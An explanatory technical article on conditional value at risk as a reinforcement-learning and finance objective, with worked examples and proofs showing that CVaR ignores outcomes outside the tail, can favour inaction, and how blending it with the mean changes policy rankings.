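# CVaR's indifference to outcomes outside the tail, and objectives that combine CVaR with the mean

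## Returns, quantiles and conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes of an uncertain quantity, such as the worst 5% of a portfolio's possible results or the worst 5% of the trips a delivery robot might make. Banks and insurers use it to measure risk. Researchers also use it as an objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, so that training favours behaviour whose bad cases are mild. At the 5% level, this objective puts no weight on the other 95% of cases. Much of the work on CVaR in sequential decisions studies the problems this causes and whether adding the mean to the objective fixes them.

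### Policies, episodes and returns

A decision-maker, such as a person, a robot's controller or a trading program, faces a problem that unfolds in steps. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, partly by chance. If the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a *Markov decision process*. A *policy* is the rule for choosing actions. It may use only the current state or the whole history so far, and it may randomise. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and its *return*, R, is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted.

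Two runs of the same policy usually produce different returns, so each policy has a distribution of returns. Ranking policies requires reducing each distribution to a single number. This is usually the mean, or expected return, written E[R].

As Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, the mean weights outcomes only by how likely they are, so the policy with the best mean may still have catastrophic runs. They mention software that looks for the shortest path to an organ during surgery, where a short path can pass too close to an artery. Someone who will run a policy ten thousand times and can pool the results may reasonably ignore this weakness, but it should matter to someone who gets only one run or can't recover from a bad one.

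The mean and CVaR rank routes differently in the Guarded Maze, a small navigation task from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022). Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard charges a random fee, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The average fee is therefore 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per crossing, and the short route has the higher mean return. In the 5% of crossings with the highest fees, the guard is always present and the fee is in the top quarter of its distribution, so it averages 32 × (1 + ln 4), or about 76 points. The long route avoids the fee and loses points only for its extra steps, so it has the higher average return over the worst 5% of episodes.

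### From the quantile to CVaR

Fix a *tail fraction* α between 0 and 1, for example 0.05. The *α-quantile* is the return at the upper edge of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$q_\alpha(R) = \min\{x : P(R \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

In finance its name is value at risk, or VaR. (If no outcomes fall in some interval and exactly a fraction α lies below it, every number in the interval is a quantile. The formula takes the lower end; Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, define VaR by the upper end. CVaR comes out the same either way.)

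The quantile, or VaR, marks where the tail begins but does not measure the losses within it. In *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) mainly criticize VaR because it cannot distinguish a case where the worse losses are only a little worse from one where they are overwhelming. CVaR is the average over the tail, so it depends on how large those losses are. It has three standard forms, all of which appear often in the literature.

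**Form 1, the average of quantiles.**

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(R)\,du$$

Take the quantile at every level u from 0 to α and average them.

**Form 2, the best benchmark.**

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{y}\; \Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(y-R)^+\big] \Big\}$$

Here (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. For each benchmark y, we subtract 1/α times the average shortfall below y from y itself, then choose the y that gives the largest result.

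**Form 3, the worst reweighting.**

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{\xi}\; E[\xi R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\;\; E[\xi]=1$$

CVaR at level α is the lowest expected return an opponent could produce by multiplying each outcome's probability by at most 1/α, with the new probabilities still adding up to one.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) introduced form 2 in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a manuscript that appeared in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000. For simplicity, they assumed that no single outcome has positive probability, and left the general case to their 2002 article. Godbout and Durand give both forms 1 and 3, and Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) give both forms 2 and 3 in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*.

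In form 3, the cap on the multipliers is 1 when α = 1, so the opponent can change nothing and CVaR is the mean. As α approaches 0, the cap grows without limit and CVaR approaches the worst possible return. CVaR never decreases as α increases. A return that is certain to be c has CVaR equal to c at every α.

### One example, three ways

Suppose a delivery robot drops its parcel in 2% of runs (a return of −50), arrives late in 8% (a return of 10), and arrives on time in 90% (a return of 20). The mean return is 0.02 × (−50) + 0.08 × 10 + 0.90 × 20 = 17.8. Let α be 0.05.

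| Return | Probability | Part of it inside the worst 5% | Multiplier in form 3 | New probability in form 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example deliberately includes an *atom*, a single value with positive probability. The probability of a return of at most x jumps from 0.02 to 0.10 at x = 10. Since 0.05 lies inside the jump, the 5% quantile is 10. The late runs make up 8% of all runs, but the 5% tail includes only 3 of those 8 percentage points. Atoms are common in simulated tasks with a fixed prize and a fixed penalty per step.

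With form 1, the quantile is −50 at levels up to 0.02 and 10 at levels from there to 0.05. The average is

(0.02 × (−50) + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = −0.7 / 0.05 = **−14**.

Evaluating form 2 at a few benchmarks y shows where its maximum lies. At y = −50 there is no shortfall, and the expression equals −50. At y = 10 only the dropped parcels fall short, by 60 each, so the expression is 10 − (0.02 × 60)/0.05 = 10 − 24 = −14. At y = 20 the late runs fall short as well, and the expression drops to 20 − 2.2/0.05 = −24. The maximum is −14, at y = 10, which is the quantile. Raising y by one unit increases the first term by 1 and the second, which is subtracted, by P(R < y)/α. The expression therefore rises while less than a fraction α of the outcomes lies below y and falls once more than α does. In the example, the slope is +0.6 between −50 and 10, and −1 between 10 and 20.

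For form 3, the cap is 1/0.05 = 20. The opponent multiplies the probability of −50 by 20, which raises it to 0.40. The remaining 0.60 goes to the next-worst outcome (a multiplier of 7.5, which is under the cap), so the on-time runs get a probability of zero. The new expected return is 0.40 × (−50) + 0.60 × 10 = −14.

Many papers, including that of Greenberg and colleagues, define CVaR as the expected return given that the return is at or below the quantile. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) note in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* that this matches CVaR exactly when R is continuous, that is, has no atoms. In the robot example, where CVaR is −14, this definition averages all the dropped and late runs, 10% of the total, and gives −2. Averaging only the runs strictly below the quantile gives −50.

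The 2002 article by Rockafellar and Uryasev is largely about this discrepancy. They "split the atom" at the quantile and count only the part that fits into the tail. CVaR then becomes a weighted average of the quantile and the mean strictly beyond it, here 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50). They also prove that CVaR changes continuously with the level, unlike the cruder average of all returns at or below the quantile. When α rises from 0.10 to 0.11 in the example, the quantile jumps from 10 to 20 and the cruder average jumps from −2 to 17.8 because it now includes every run, while CVaR moves from −2 to 0.

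They also show that CVaR equals the worst outcome if that outcome has probability α or more, which matters when a task has few distinct returns. For the robot, CVaR is −50 for any α up to 0.02. A CVaR objective with a small α can therefore become a worst-case objective unintentionally.

The example also illustrates the complaint about VaR. If the return for a dropped parcel were −5,000 instead of −50, the 5% quantile would still be 10, but CVaR would fall to −1,994.

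Form 1 suits estimating CVaR from data. With 1,000 sampled episodes and α = 0.05, the estimate is the average of the 50 lowest returns. Form 3 links CVaR to robustness, since a policy with a high CVaR also has a high mean under any distortion of the probabilities within the cap. Form 2 makes optimisation practical. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that the decision and the benchmark y can be optimised together, without first computing a quantile for each candidate decision, and that doing so usually gives the quantile as well. Luo and Delage explain that Form 2 also helps when the decision is a policy, because once y is fixed, the remaining task is to minimise the expected shortfall E[(y − R)⁺]. This is an ordinary expectation, which a planner can handle by tracking the reward collected so far.

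### Static and nested CVaR

Static CVaR, defined above, applies the formula once, to the episode's total return. Nested CVaR, also called iterated or dynamic CVaR, applies it at every step to the value of the rest of the episode. Wang and colleagues describe nested CVaR as more conservative than static CVaR. From here on, "CVaR" alone means static CVaR.

### Signs and symbols

R is always a return, so higher is better. The tail is the lower one, and α is its size: α = 0.05 refers to the worst 5%, and a smaller α means more caution. The letter λ is the weight on CVaR when an objective mixes it with the mean,

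$$(1-\lambda)\,E[R] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R),$$

so λ = 0 is the mean alone and λ = 1 is CVaR alone. (Such a mean–CVaR blend belongs to the spectral risk measures, weighted averages of all the quantiles in which worse quantiles never get less weight than better ones.)

Many papers reverse these conventions. In finance the random quantity is usually a loss or cost L, the bad tail is the upper one, and the level is the share of outcomes *outside* the tail. The two papers by Rockafellar and Uryasev use this convention, with typical levels such as 0.95 and 0.99. Current work on learned policies uses it too. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) trains a hedging agent to minimise the CVaR of its summed costs, with the factor 1/(1 − α) where the formulas above have 1/α.

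| | Returns, lower tail (used here) | Losses or costs, upper tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level for the worst 5% | α = 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Goal | maximise CVaR | minimise CVaR |
| Form 2 | max over y of y − E[(y − R)⁺]/α | min over z of z + E[(L − z)⁺]/(1 − level) |
| CVaR in the robot example | −14 | 14 |

We convert one column to the other by setting L = −R, replacing the level with 1 − α, substituting y = −z and flipping the sign of the result. Hau and colleagues note that the different formulations rank policies identically once the rewards and level match. However, the level is easy to misread. An α of 0.95 in the 2002 article means considering only the worst 5% of outcomes, whereas in the left-hand column it would mean averaging nearly all of them, which is close to maximising the mean.

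"Mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" can each mean either CVaR or one of the conditional averages that differ from it when the distribution has atoms. "Mean-CVaR" can refer to a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, but Wang and colleagues use it for the problem of maximising the expected return subject to a constraint on CVaR.

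## Proofs: what CVaR ignores and when it prefers inaction

In the robot example, the opponent in form 3 gave the on-time runs a probability of zero, so raising their return from 20 to 20,000 would leave the 5% CVaR at −14, even though the mean would rise from 17.8 to 17,999.8.

### Why the body drops out

This holds in general because Form 1 uses only quantiles at levels up to α. Any two policies that share those quantiles have the same CVaR, however much their other quantiles differ.

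To conclude that better good outcomes earn no credit, we also have to check that they leave the lower quantiles alone. Write q for the α-quantile of R. Let R′ equal R wherever R is at or below q, and let it exceed R by any amount wherever R is above q. For any x up to q, the runs with R′ ≤ x are exactly the runs with R ≤ x, because those runs have not changed and no other run has moved down. The two distributions agree up to q, so their quantiles agree up to level α, and

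$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R') = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R).$$

Making the good outcomes worse doesn't change CVaR either, provided none of them falls below q. If the distribution has an atom at q, even some outcomes equal to q don't matter. For example, the robot could turn the late runs outside its 5% tail into on-time runs and still score −14.

*A Theory for Measures of Tail Risk* calls a measure that depends only on the distribution beyond some quantile a *tail risk measure*, with VaR and CVaR as the elementary examples. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) points out that the mean is not one. *Problem-driven scenario generation* (2015) uses the fact that tail risk measures depend only on the tail as the basis of a method for generating the scenarios that an optimiser works with.

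The same conclusion follows from Form 3. Suppose the opponent leaves some probability on an outcome above q. The outcomes at or below q have a total original probability of at least α, and the cap lets the opponent multiply their probabilities by up to 1/α, so their total can reach 1. The opponent can then lower the expected return by moving the probability from above q to these outcomes. The worst case therefore gives every outcome above q a probability of zero.

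*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) gives a small decision problem in which the first move leads to one state with probability 0.9 and to a worse one with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1 the opponent raises the 0.1 to 1, so the calculation ignores the state that nine runs in ten would reach. *ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) makes the opponent a second learning program, which may distort the probabilities at each step within a total budget of 1/α per episode. The agent maximises its mean return in the distorted world. The paper proves that the agent's policy at the equilibrium of this game is CVaR-optimal if both programs are flexible enough to represent their best strategies, so maximising CVaR amounts to maximising the mean in a world without the good outcomes.

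### Four policies

Suppose three active policies, A, B and C, each have a 5% chance of the same accident. A fourth policy, Idle, does nothing and always returns 0.

| Policy | Return in the accident (5%) | Return otherwise (95%) | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −100 | 0 | −5 | −100 | −50 | −25 |
| B | −100 | 50 | 42.5 | −100 | −25 | 12.5 |
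| C | −120 | 100 | 89 | −120 | −10 | 45 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.05, Idle ranks first by CVaR. A and B tie, although B is never worse than A and is 50 points better in 95% of runs. C ranks last despite having by far the best mean.

The tie depends on α. It holds for every tail fraction up to 0.05 and breaks as soon as α is larger, because the tail then takes in some of A's zeros and B's fifties. At α = 0.1 it is half accidents and half ordinary runs, which gives −50 for A and −25 for B. C moves further: it overtakes A at α = 0.06, B at 0.07 and Idle at 0.11. By α = 0.2 the ranking is the same as the ranking by mean. A designer who sets α to 0.05 because that is the customary figure has, in this problem, chosen to do nothing. (A mean–CVaR blend can order the four differently again, depending on λ.)

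### Monotone, but not strictly

CVaR is *monotone*. If R′ is at least as high as R in every outcome, then each quantile of R′ is at least as high as the matching quantile of R, so the average over the tail is at least as high too. An improvement therefore never lowers CVaR, but it can leave CVaR unchanged, as B and A show, so CVaR is not *strictly* monotone.

*Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018) gives the condition for a *coherent* risk measure to be strictly monotone. Coherent measures are monotone, never penalise diversification, and scale and shift along with the returns. Each has a worst-case form like form 3, with its own set of permitted multipliers ξ. The measure is strictly monotone if and only if, for every return R, the worst-case multipliers are positive on almost every outcome.

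Their proof uses costs, but it carries over to returns and is short. Write ρ for the measure. Suppose that worst-case multipliers are always positive, and that R′ is never below R and sometimes above it. Let ξ be the worst-case multipliers for R′. Then

$$\rho(R') = E[\xi R'] > E[\xi R] \ge \rho(R).$$

The strict inequality holds because ξ gives weight to the outcomes where R′ is better. The last step holds because ξ is only one of the reweightings the opponent could use against R. For the converse, suppose the worst-case ξ for some R is zero on an event G with positive probability. If we add one point to the return whenever G occurs, the same ξ still gives the old expected return, so the new score can't be higher than the old one. By monotonicity it can't be lower either, so the score stays the same.

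CVaR fails this test at every α below 1 because its multipliers are zero above the α-quantile. A spectral risk measure passes exactly when it gives every quantile some weight, as the mean does.

Nested CVaR fails it too. In an example by Shapiro and Ugurlu, a process enters a low-cost or high-cost branch with equal probability, and each branch then splits evenly again. At the end, the decision-maker picks a number x between 1 and 2, and the cost is x in the low-cost branch and 4x in the high-cost branch. With α below one half, nested CVaR here equals the largest possible cost. Picking 1 everywhere gives a largest cost of 4. Picking 1 in the high-cost branch and 2 in the low-cost branch also gives 4, so this policy is optimal too, even though its cost in the low-cost branch is twice what it could be.

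*Risk averse stochastic programming* (2018) gives the general result that good choices at the later stage are sufficient for an optimal plan but, without strict monotonicity, not necessary. Shapiro and Li (2026) make the same point about nested measures in general in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. Rigter and colleagues show that ties also arise under static CVaR in sequential problems.

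### What every risk-averse person would agree on

*Second-order stochastic dominance* is the usual way to test whether the tie between A and B can be defended as a matter of taste. R dominates R′ in this sense if its expected shortfall E[(y − R)⁺] is no larger than that of R′ for every target y. Everyone who likes higher returns and dislikes risk (that is, has an increasing, concave utility function) then finds R at least as good as R′.

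Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002), in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, restated this relation in terms of tail averages. In the notation used here, R dominates R′ exactly when

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(R) \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_p(R') \quad\text{for every } p \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

The link is form 2. Multiplied by p, it becomes

$$p\,\mathrm{CVaR}_p(R) = \max_y \{\, p\,y - E[(y-R)^+] \,\}.$$

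If R has the smaller shortfall at every y, the expression in braces is at least as large for R at every y, so its maximum is too. The converse holds because the two sides are convex conjugates, so each function determines the other.

The *absolute Lorenz curve* is the graph of p × CVaR_p against p. It starts at 0 and ends at the mean. Dominance compares two policies along the whole curve, whereas a CVaR objective compares them at a single point on it, so a CVaR objective never ranks a dominated policy strictly above the policy that dominates it. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński note that models that trade the mean against a typical measure of spread, such as the variance, can select a dominated policy.

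However, comparing two curves at a single point doesn't show where they separate. The curves of A and B both fall to −5 at p = 0.05, but from there A's stays flat while B's climbs to 42.5. B dominates A, and anyone who values every extra point strictly prefers B, so the tie is an error by their standard.

The same reasoning shows that if only one policy maximises CVaR, no available policy dominates it, because a dominating policy would have at least as high a CVaR and would be a second maximiser. If several policies maximise CVaR, some may dominate others, and maximising CVaR does not rule out the dominated ones.

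The curves for Idle and C, however, cross at p = 0.11, so neither dominates the other and risk-averse people can disagree about which is better. C offers an average gain of 95 and an average loss of 6. Someone who weighs each point lost k times as heavily as each point gained would therefore take C when k is 15 and stay idle when k is 16. Ranking Idle above C is coherent, but it requires a strong dislike of losses.

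### When doing nothing wins

Suppose a passive policy always returns c. If an active policy returns less than c with probability α or more, its CVaR is below c, no matter how good its other outcomes are. The proof again uses form 1. Every quantile at a level below α is less than c, so their average, the CVaR, is too. At α = 0.05, CVaR therefore ranks Idle above the other three policies. It would still rank Idle above C if C returned a million in the other 95% of runs.

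When the probability of a loss is smaller than α, the tail has room for some gains. An active policy that loses L with probability p and otherwise gains G has

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{-pL + (\alpha - p)G}{\alpha}, \qquad p < \alpha,$$

which is positive only if G is larger than L × p/(α − p). The requirement rises steeply as p approaches α.

| Probability of losing 100 | Gain above which the mean favours acting | Gain above which CVaR at α = 0.05 favours acting |
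| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | 25 |
| 2% | 2.04 | 66.7 |
| 4% | 4.17 | 400 |
| 5% | 5.26 | no gain is enough |

If a return is certain to be 0, adding any chance of a loss lowers CVaR, but adding a chance of a gain raises it only if the gain occurs in more than a fraction 1 − α of runs (95% at α = 0.05).

Rigter and colleagues calculated a case in which this asymmetry determines the optimal policy. In their Betting Game, a player starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 units in each of ten rounds. A bet wins its own amount with probability 0.7, wins ten times that amount with probability 0.05, and loses with probability 0.25. The mean-maximising policy ends with about 42 units on average, but in its worst 2% of runs the player loses everything. At α = 0.02, the CVaR-optimal policy never bets and always ends with 5 units. This leaves the player 5 units better off in those worst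 runs but lowers the average final amount by nearly 37.

### Ties, inaction and lost training signal

Ties and a preference for inaction both arise because CVaR gives zero weight to outcomes outside the tail, but they need different fixes. When A, B and C are the only options, A and B tie for the highest CVaR at α = 0.05, and using the mean to break the tie picks B. When Idle is also available, it alone has the highest CVaR, so there is no tie to break. Rigter and colleagues' tie-breaking method never bets in the Betting Game at α = 0.02 either. Changing that result requires a larger α or an objective that trades some CVaR for a better mean.

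Training can also fail when the CVaR-optimal policy is unique, active and excellent. Suppose a learner's policy returns −100 when it fails and 50 when it succeeds. With a failure rate of 1%, its CVaR at α = 0.05 is (−1 + 2)/0.05 = 20, which beats Idle. But its CVaR is −100 both when it fails half the time and when it has improved enough to fail only 6% of the time, so the objective doesn't reward that progress. A CVaR policy gradient updates the policy from only the worst 5% of sampled episodes, which here would almost always be all failures, with no successes to compare them with. Because of this *blindness to success*, the learner may never reach the policy that CVaR itself ranks highest, regardless of that policy's mean.

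### The case for looking only at the tail

One could reply that a tail measure is supposed to leave out the body of the distribution. Finance has good reasons for wanting such a measure, and theorists have derived CVaR (also called expected shortfall) from explicit principles. Wang and Zitikis showed in 2021 that four axioms single it out, as *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) recounts. Under one of them, "no reward for concentration", positions that suffer their worst losses in the same event get no discount for diversification. In *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) replaced that axiom with a weaker aversion to concentration and still arrived at CVaR. They justify the aversion by a regulator's attitude to risks that strike together.

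A regulator, however, can focus on the losses that others might have to bear, because the bank picks the portfolio and its owners already have good reason to care about profit. When CVaR is the sole objective of a learned policy, no one attends to the outcomes outside the tail. Consistent with this, the same article by Han and colleagues also provides axioms for choosing a portfolio, as opposed to assessing one, and the criterion there combines CVaR with the mean.

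There is also an argument for prioritizing the tail when choosing policies. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that is best for most patients but harms a few. A doctor may prefer a gentler treatment even if most patients then do slightly worse. That seems right when the loss is slight, but CVaR doesn't limit how much worse most patients can do. CVaR with a small α is close to planning for the worst case, which Rigter warns can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases for the sake of a very unlikely one.

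The argument doesn't justify ties in CVaR. B does no worse than A in the tail, so even someone who cares about the tail above all else has no reason to pick A. Robustness doesn't justify the ties either, because B does at least as well as A under every reweighting of the outcomes. If the decision-maker doesn't care whether an ordinary run returns 0 or 50, the reward function is wrong and should give both outcomes the same reward. The argument also doesn't justify losing training signal, which is a problem even for people who only want a high CVaR.

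It is much stronger as a defence of inaction. Keeping an aircraft on the ground in a storm is sensible, and so is refusing a potentially ruinous bet. A pure CVaR objective is suitable when the passive option is acceptable, the stakes of a single run are what matters, and the decision-maker would turn down any gain, however large, that came with a probability α of ending up worse off than by doing nothing. In many applications, the total over many runs matters more than any single run. Over 100 independent runs, C suffers about five accidents on average and about ten in the worst 5% of cases, so its total return averages 8,900 and has a 5% CVaR of around 7,800, compared with a total of 0 for Idle. An operator who can pool the runs but applies CVaR to each one separately will reject C because of a risk that mostly averages out.

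## Proofs: what changes when the mean is added

Adding the mean to the objective gives outcomes outside the tail some weight. For every λ below 1, the mean–CVaR blend ranks B above A, and it ranks an active policy above Idle if the policy's gain is large enough. The size of the required gain depends on how the blend weights the quantiles.

### What each outcome weighs

The mean is CVaR at α = 1, so form 1 makes it the plain average of all the quantiles. Weighting the mean by 1 − λ and CVaR by λ gives the blend's score:

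$$J_\lambda(R) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,q_u(R)\,du, \qquad \phi(u) = \begin{cases} 1-\lambda+\lambda/\alpha & \text{if } u \le \alpha, \\ 1-\lambda & \text{if } u > \alpha. \end{cases}$$

At α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the weight is 10.5 in the tail and 0.5 in the body, a ratio of 21. An equal mix of mean and CVaR therefore weights bad runs much more heavily than good ones. The ratio is 1 + λ/(α(1 − λ)), so reducing α to 0.01 with λ still at 0.5 raises it to 101.

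The total weight on the tail is w = λ + (1 − λ)α, which is 0.525 here, so an accident that happens in 5% of runs counts as if it happened in 52.5% of them. If an active policy loses L in exactly a fraction α of runs and gains G in the rest, the blend ranks it above a guaranteed 0 when (1 − w)G > wL.

| λ | Weight on a 5% accident (w), α = 0.05 | Gain above which acting beats a certain 0, for a loss of 100 |
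| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 5.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.2875 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 110.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 953 |
| 0.99 | 0.9905 | 10,426 |
| 1 | 1 | no gain is enough |

Under pure CVaR, no gain outside the tail can outweigh an accident with 5% probability. Adding the mean makes this possible, but at λ = 0.99 a designer might not notice the difference.

Because the blend counts gains, maximizing it may select a policy for a prize that its operator will never see. Suppose one ordinary run in a million earns ten billion points. This adds 10,000 to the mean and 5,000 to the blend at λ = 0.5, but doesn't change the 5% CVaR. Shapiro and Li show that a tiny probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome can shift CVaR, or any other coherent spectral measure, by an arbitrary amount. The blend inherits this sensitivity, and the mean makes it equally sensitive to extremely good outcomes, which CVaR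 ignores. The reward function therefore has to be accurate at the top of its range as well as at the bottom.

### Coherent and strictly monotone

In symbols, the four conditions that make a score ρ *coherent* are, for all returns R and R′:

- If R′ is at least as high as R in every outcome, then ρ(R′) ≥ ρ(R).
- ρ(R + R′) ≥ ρ(R) + ρ(R′), so holding two risks together is never worse than scoring them apart.
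- ρ(hR) = hρ(R) for every positive number h.
- ρ(R + c) = ρ(R) + c for every constant c.

The mean and CVaR both satisfy all four conditions. Multiplying each condition for the mean by 1 − λ and the same condition for CVaR by λ, then adding the two, gives the condition for the blend. The fourth also requires the weights to sum to one, which they do. Acerbi proves this for weighted averages of coherent measures in general in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (2001), a preprint of *Spectral measures of risk* (2002). His main theorem is that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent if and only if its weights are non-negative, never increase from a worse quantile to a better one, and sum to one. VaR is not coherent because it puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on the worse ones.

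The blend's weights meet the theorem's conditions whenever λ is between 0 and 1, so the blend is a spectral risk measure in that range. The weights drop by λ/α at the edge of the tail, and their total is α × λ/α + (1 − λ) = 1. Outside that range, the conditions fail. If λ is above 1, the body's weight is negative, so improving an ordinary run would lower the score. If λ is negative, good outcomes get more weight than bad ones. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, name the blend as a familiar special case of the spectral objectives they use in reinforcement learning.

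When λ is below 1, the blend gives every quantile some weight, so unlike CVaR it is also strictly monotone. It scores B above A by 47.5 × (1 − λ). Acerbi, considering a similar case, remarks that an investor who cares about differences outside the tail may find the tail average unsatisfactory at any α. He suggests weights that are positive at every level.

Adding the mean still leaves some ties. If B's 50 in ordinary runs is replaced with a fair gamble between 0 and 100, the mean is still 42.5 and the 5% CVaR is still −100, so every blend gives the two versions the same score. A CVaR constraint and the lexicographic rule can't separate them either, since they use the same two numbers. Yet anyone who is strictly risk-averse prefers the original B. The blend weights all outcomes outside the tail equally, so it is indifferent to how widely they are spread at a given average, and the same holds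 inside the tail. A spectral measure penalises every such spread only if its weights fall strictly from the worst quantile to the best.

### The four policies ranked by blend

At α = 0.05 each policy's score is a straight line in λ.

| λ | A | B | C | Idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −5 | 42.5 | 89 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −24 | 14 | 47.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −43 | −14.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −52.5 | −28.75 | −15.5 | 0 |
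| 0.8 | −81 | −71.5 | −78.2 | 0 |
| 1 | −100 | −100 | −120 | 0 |

C's score is 89 − 209λ, which reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.426, so C scores highest below that value and Idle scores highest above it. B never scores highest, because it beats Idle only when λ is below 0.30, where C is well ahead of both, and beats C only when λ is above 0.70, where Idle is ahead of both. A designer who raises λ from 0.42 to 0.43 for slightly more caution switches the chosen policy from C to Idle, which does nothing, and the mean drops from 89 to 0.

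B is still a reasonable choice, with a higher mean than Idle and a higher CVaR than C. Maximizing the mean subject to a CVaR of at least −100 selects B, because the constraint excludes C and B has the highest mean of the remaining three.

The constraint's apparent advantage disappears if we can choose between policies at random. Suppose we toss a fair coin before each run and follow C on heads and Idle on tails. The return is −120 with probability 0.025, 0 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.475, so the mean is 44.5. Half of the worst 5% of runs are accidents that return −120 and half are idle runs that return 0, so CVaR is −60. Both figures are better than B's, which has a mean of 42.5 and a CVaR of −100.

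B is therefore not the best option under any blend. At every λ, the coin flip scores 44.5 − 104.5λ, which is higher than B's score and exactly halfway between the scores of C and Idle. So at least one of C and Idle scores at least as high as the flip, which means it beats B.

If randomising is allowed, the constraint no longer selects B either. Following C in five runs out of six and Idle in the sixth gives a CVaR of exactly −100 and a mean of 74.2. Some users will have good reason to refuse to randomise. Once the coin has landed on C, that run has a CVaR of −120, and the fairness of the toss doesn't help the person exposed to it. The fair coin flip's worst outcome is also worse than B's (−120 against −100), and for α below 0.03 B has the better CVaR. For someone who has to commit openly to one of the four policies and stick to it, B is a sensible compromise that a blend never selects.

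### Why mixing usually does worse than this

The coin flip's CVaR was exactly the average of the CVaRs of C and Idle. This was the best result possible. For any two policies with returns R₁ and R₂, let M be the return from following the first with probability p and the second otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(M) \le p\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_1) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_2).$$

In other words, CVaR is *convex* in the distribution of returns. The proof uses form 2. For a fixed benchmark y, the expression y − E[(y − R)⁺]/α is linear in the probabilities, so its value for the mixture M is the average of its values for R₁ and R₂. CVaR is the maximum of this expression over y. At the y that maximizes it for M, the values for R₁ and R₂ are at most their own maxima, so the CVaR of M can't exceed the average of the CVaRs of R₁ and R₂.

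Shapiro and Li give the same argument for costs, where the maximum becomes a minimum and the inequality reverses. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, gives a longer proof using quantiles and credits Pertaia and Uryasev with the shorter one. The inequality is also a lemma in *RACER* (2024), a reinforcement learning paper about fast driving. *RACER* calls the difference between the two sides the "CVaR gap" and finds that it closely tracks how far apart the tails of the mixed distributions are.

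The gap is zero when one benchmark is best for both policies. At α = 0.05, any y from −120 to 100 is best for C, because exactly 5% of its outcomes lie below each of these values. This range includes y = 0, which is best for Idle, so the gap for the coin flip is zero.

At α = 0.1, C and Idle no longer share a best benchmark, which is 100 for C and still 0 for Idle. C's CVaR is −10, Idle's is 0, and the coin flip's is (0.025 × (−120) + 0.075 × 0)/0.1 = −30, worse than either policy alone. A lemma by Tselishchev shows that the loss arises because the tail of a mixture need not contain the same share of each policy's runs. Here the worst 10% of the mixture contains the worst 5% of C's runs and 15% of Idle's. When C runs alone at this α, half of its tail consists of ordinary runs worth 100. In the mixture, Idle's zeros take the place of those runs in the tail, while the accidents remain. B's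 CVaR at α = 0.1 is −25, so the coin flip no longer beats B on both mean and CVaR.

The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' means, so the blend, a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR, is convex in the distribution, as CVaR is. A mixture therefore never scores higher than its best component, and there is no reason to randomise when maximising either the blend or CVaR alone. This is consistent with a result by Bäuerle and Ott, recounted in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014), that some deterministic policy achieves the best CVaR, provided it can depend on the reward collected so far.

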